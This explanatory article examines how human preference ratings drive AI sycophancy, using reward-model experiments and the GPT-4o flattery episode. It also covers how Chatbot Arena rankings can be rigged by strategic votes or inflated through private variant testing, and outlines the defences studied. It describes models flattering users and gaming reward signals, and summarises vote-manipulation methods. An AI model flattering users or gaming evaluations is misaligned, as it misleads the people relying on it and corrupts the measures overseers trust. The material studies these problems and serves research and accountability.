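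Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others.

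Preference training should therefore reduce sycophancy on most of these prompts. But the prompts all have factual answers. GPT-4o's worst replies validated people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans, where there may be no simple factual error to correct.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the trained model that would stop training from increasing agreement. To make this change, the developer subtracts a penalty of log(m₁ / m₀) / β, when positive, from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false belief. In the example at a tilt strength of 10, the penalty is about 0.395, nearly all of the plausible answers' lead of 0.405. The penalty returns agreement to its starting rate, so any sycophancy that was already there remains. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when the agreement lies only in what a text leaves out. The researchers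 did not train a model with their penalty, but they report that earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar one.

### How far the votes were to blame

Honest ratings could have contributed to the GPT-4o episode if users found agreement kind or supportive, or if they shared the mistake that the model endorsed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect of shared mistakes is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. ChatGPT users give thumbs ratings to answers to their own prompts, while hired annotators usually judge answers to someone else's. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by comparing models trained on the two kinds of rating.

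OpenAI's evidence is also incomplete. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. It also suspected other changes, including those to the model's memory of past conversations, although it had no evidence that memory makes sycophancy worse in general. Neither account reports an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal and kept everything else the same, which would show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

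It is a little unclear how new the signal was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never before used a reward based on thumbs data. But in the first account, OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the signals it uses to teach its models. It may have used them earlier in some other way.

The votes were probably a cause, but OpenAI chose how much weight to give them and released the update despite its testers' doubts. The ratings also did not show what mattered most, whether users would still approve of the advice after acting on it, because a thumbs-up records a reaction that may not last. Collecting more ratings would not have helped, because flattery can please a minority as easily as a majority. The average rating could still have gone up if a few users were seriously harmed while millions felt slightly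 better.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators have called themselves LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. Arena counts only votes cast before the models' names appear. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to these votes and rescale the scores so that a model with a 400-point lead over another has 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote between them. A model with a 100-point lead would win 64% of the time.

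Arena raised money in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). Arena put its annualised revenue at $100 million in June. It sells analyses of users' feedback to AI developers and other companies, so it can earn money from the firms whose models it ranks.

Unlike most hired annotators, visitors to Chatbot Arena have the information they need to vote strategically. They can look up the scores to see which model ranks just above the one they support, and they can vote as often as the site's limits allow.

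### Simulated vote rigging

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, studied how much a dishonest voter could change a model's ranking. They ran their experiments on a copy of about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models to avoid contaminating the real ranking. They had warned Chatbot Arena's operators of the risk in September 2024.

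An attacker who rigs only the contests that include the favoured model gains little, because each model appears in only about 1% of contests. But the Bradley-Terry fit uses every vote to set every score, so the attacker can also help the favoured model by rigging contests between other models. For example, a vote for a third model over the rival ranked just above the favoured model lowers the rival's score, and the favoured model may then overtake it.

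In the main experiment, the researchers added 20,000 votes, a little over 1% of the total, and assumed that the attacker knew which models were answering. Manipulating only the favoured model's own contests raised it by about four places on average, while manipulating every contest raised it by about ten. The second approach still raised the model by five or six places when it never appeared in the attacker's contests. Min and colleagues say that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank. This is plausible where scores are close together, but the larger gains took thousands of votes.

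In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 earlier votes, the attacker had to guess the models' identities. An attacker with access to the voting records moved a model up about five places on average, and one who could see only the public scores moved it up about three. Min and colleagues could also manipulate Arena's separate ranking that corrects for the length of answers.

They tested three defences:

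- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest form of attack.
- Comparing each user's votes with the normal pattern caught cruder attacks, but an attacker who mixed in ordinary votes escaped most of the time and kept most of the gain.
- Discarding votes that contradict the models' past results reduced the gain. Even the strictest version, which threw out wins by a model whose predicted chance was below 30%, left the attacker six or seven places better off.

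The last of these defences also discards honest votes, a drawback that the simulation does not measure. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter removes the votes of the 25% who prefer the weaker model. Like a majority label, this treats a minority preference as an error, and it would make the stronger model's lead look larger than it is.

These attacks were simulations, and no confirmed case of such rigging on the live site appears to be public. In a separate study, researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes put a different model in first place, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Both votes were losses by the leader, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected losses lower a model's score most, because the score is fitted by comparing the model's actual wins with its predicted ones.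 On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgments to change the leader.

Nobody attacked the ranking in that study. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would matter most, and random errors would rarely fall on exactly those two votes. The result still means that the top two models were practically tied, so a company had little reason to boast about being first.

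Errors in training feedback that push labels in the same direction do not cancel out when developers pool the labels, and they can grow during training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about labels distorted by strain.

### Private tests and unpublished scores

The documented disputes about Chatbot Arena concern how companies used genuine votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit covering about 2 million contests and 243 models, found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site under code names. It counted 27 such variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Only the score of the version a company finally released had to appear in the ranking. Several of the study's authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

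Choosing the best of several tested variants raises the expected score because the winner may be better at attracting votes or may have received favorable voters by chance. To measure the effect of chance alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

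Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but only about 50 from testing twenty. The gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are assumed to vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty 1.87, so the two results imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena's operators also criticise the researchers for choosing the spread arbitrarily. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests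 and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

Arena's figure seems to account only for luck. By a rough calculation, the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high if each had received 3,000 votes. New votes correct that error, but not the effect of choosing among variants that really differ. Arena considers this selection a benefit, since a good test should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if votes measure quality, but if voters also reward flattery or length, a company that picks the most popular of 27 variants also selects for those traits. Shapira and colleagues found much the same effect when they kept the highest-scoring of many answers.

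The two sides also disagreed on several matters of fact.

| Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data | Open models make up 40.9% | The figures nearly agree. Adding the 29.7% for models with public weights but restrictive licences or undisclosed training gives 38.6% |
| Private testing was an unstated policy | The policy has been public since March 2024 | The policy was public, but Arena promised only afterwards to say explicitly that companies may test several variants |
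| A few large companies received special treatment | Any company may test as many models as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine | Equal permission helps only those who know of it. The audit found no private tests by academic laboratories |
| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9% | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge | The experiment shows a gain on similar prompts, but not in votes from people |

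The policy published by LMSYS (2024) allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. The operators added that they publish scores only for models that companies release, and said this prevents a company from simply reporting its highest test score. The programmer Simon Willison found this unconvincing because a company can see its private scores before deciding which model to release. The public does not see the other variants' scores.

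Private testing also gives companies data, because those that run their own models can record every prompt the site sends them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts. How many prompts a company receives depends partly on how often the site shows its models. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

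### Llama 4 and the rules since then

In early April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were puzzled because the model they could download did not seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the version on the site may have been slightly different from the public one and "optimized for conversationality".

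The operators confirmed that the versions differed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They released the results of more than 2,000 of the customised model's contests, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten their rules. They did not claim that any votes were false, but the votes were for a model that the public could not use.

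Arena has since changed several rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now explicitly allows every company to test several variants before release, subject to capacity. The operators began a public list of retired models in June 2025, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests while only 47 were officially retired. They also promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. Sharing the votes makes the ranking easier to audit, but in Min and colleagues' simulation, an attacker with the full voting records did better than one who saw only the scores.

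Other changes address companies that choose among many variants or release a different version from the one ranked. In its reply to the audit, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, requires a company to keep a model available to the site for at least 30 days. For a model ranked before its public release, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires the company to confirm in writing that the public will get the same version, so a case like Maverick's would now break an explicit rule. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can be retested.

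Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to go further by publishing the score of every variant tested and setting a public limit, such as three variants per company at a time. LMArena has not adopted the first proposal. Under its later policy, it still shares the results of anonymous tests privately with the company. A developer can therefore still test many versions on the site's users, keep the one users like best and leave the other scores unpublished.

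In October 2026 Arena also introduced a preliminary alignment ranking, which covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. A user who is pleased with an answer could easily miss any of these faults when voting.
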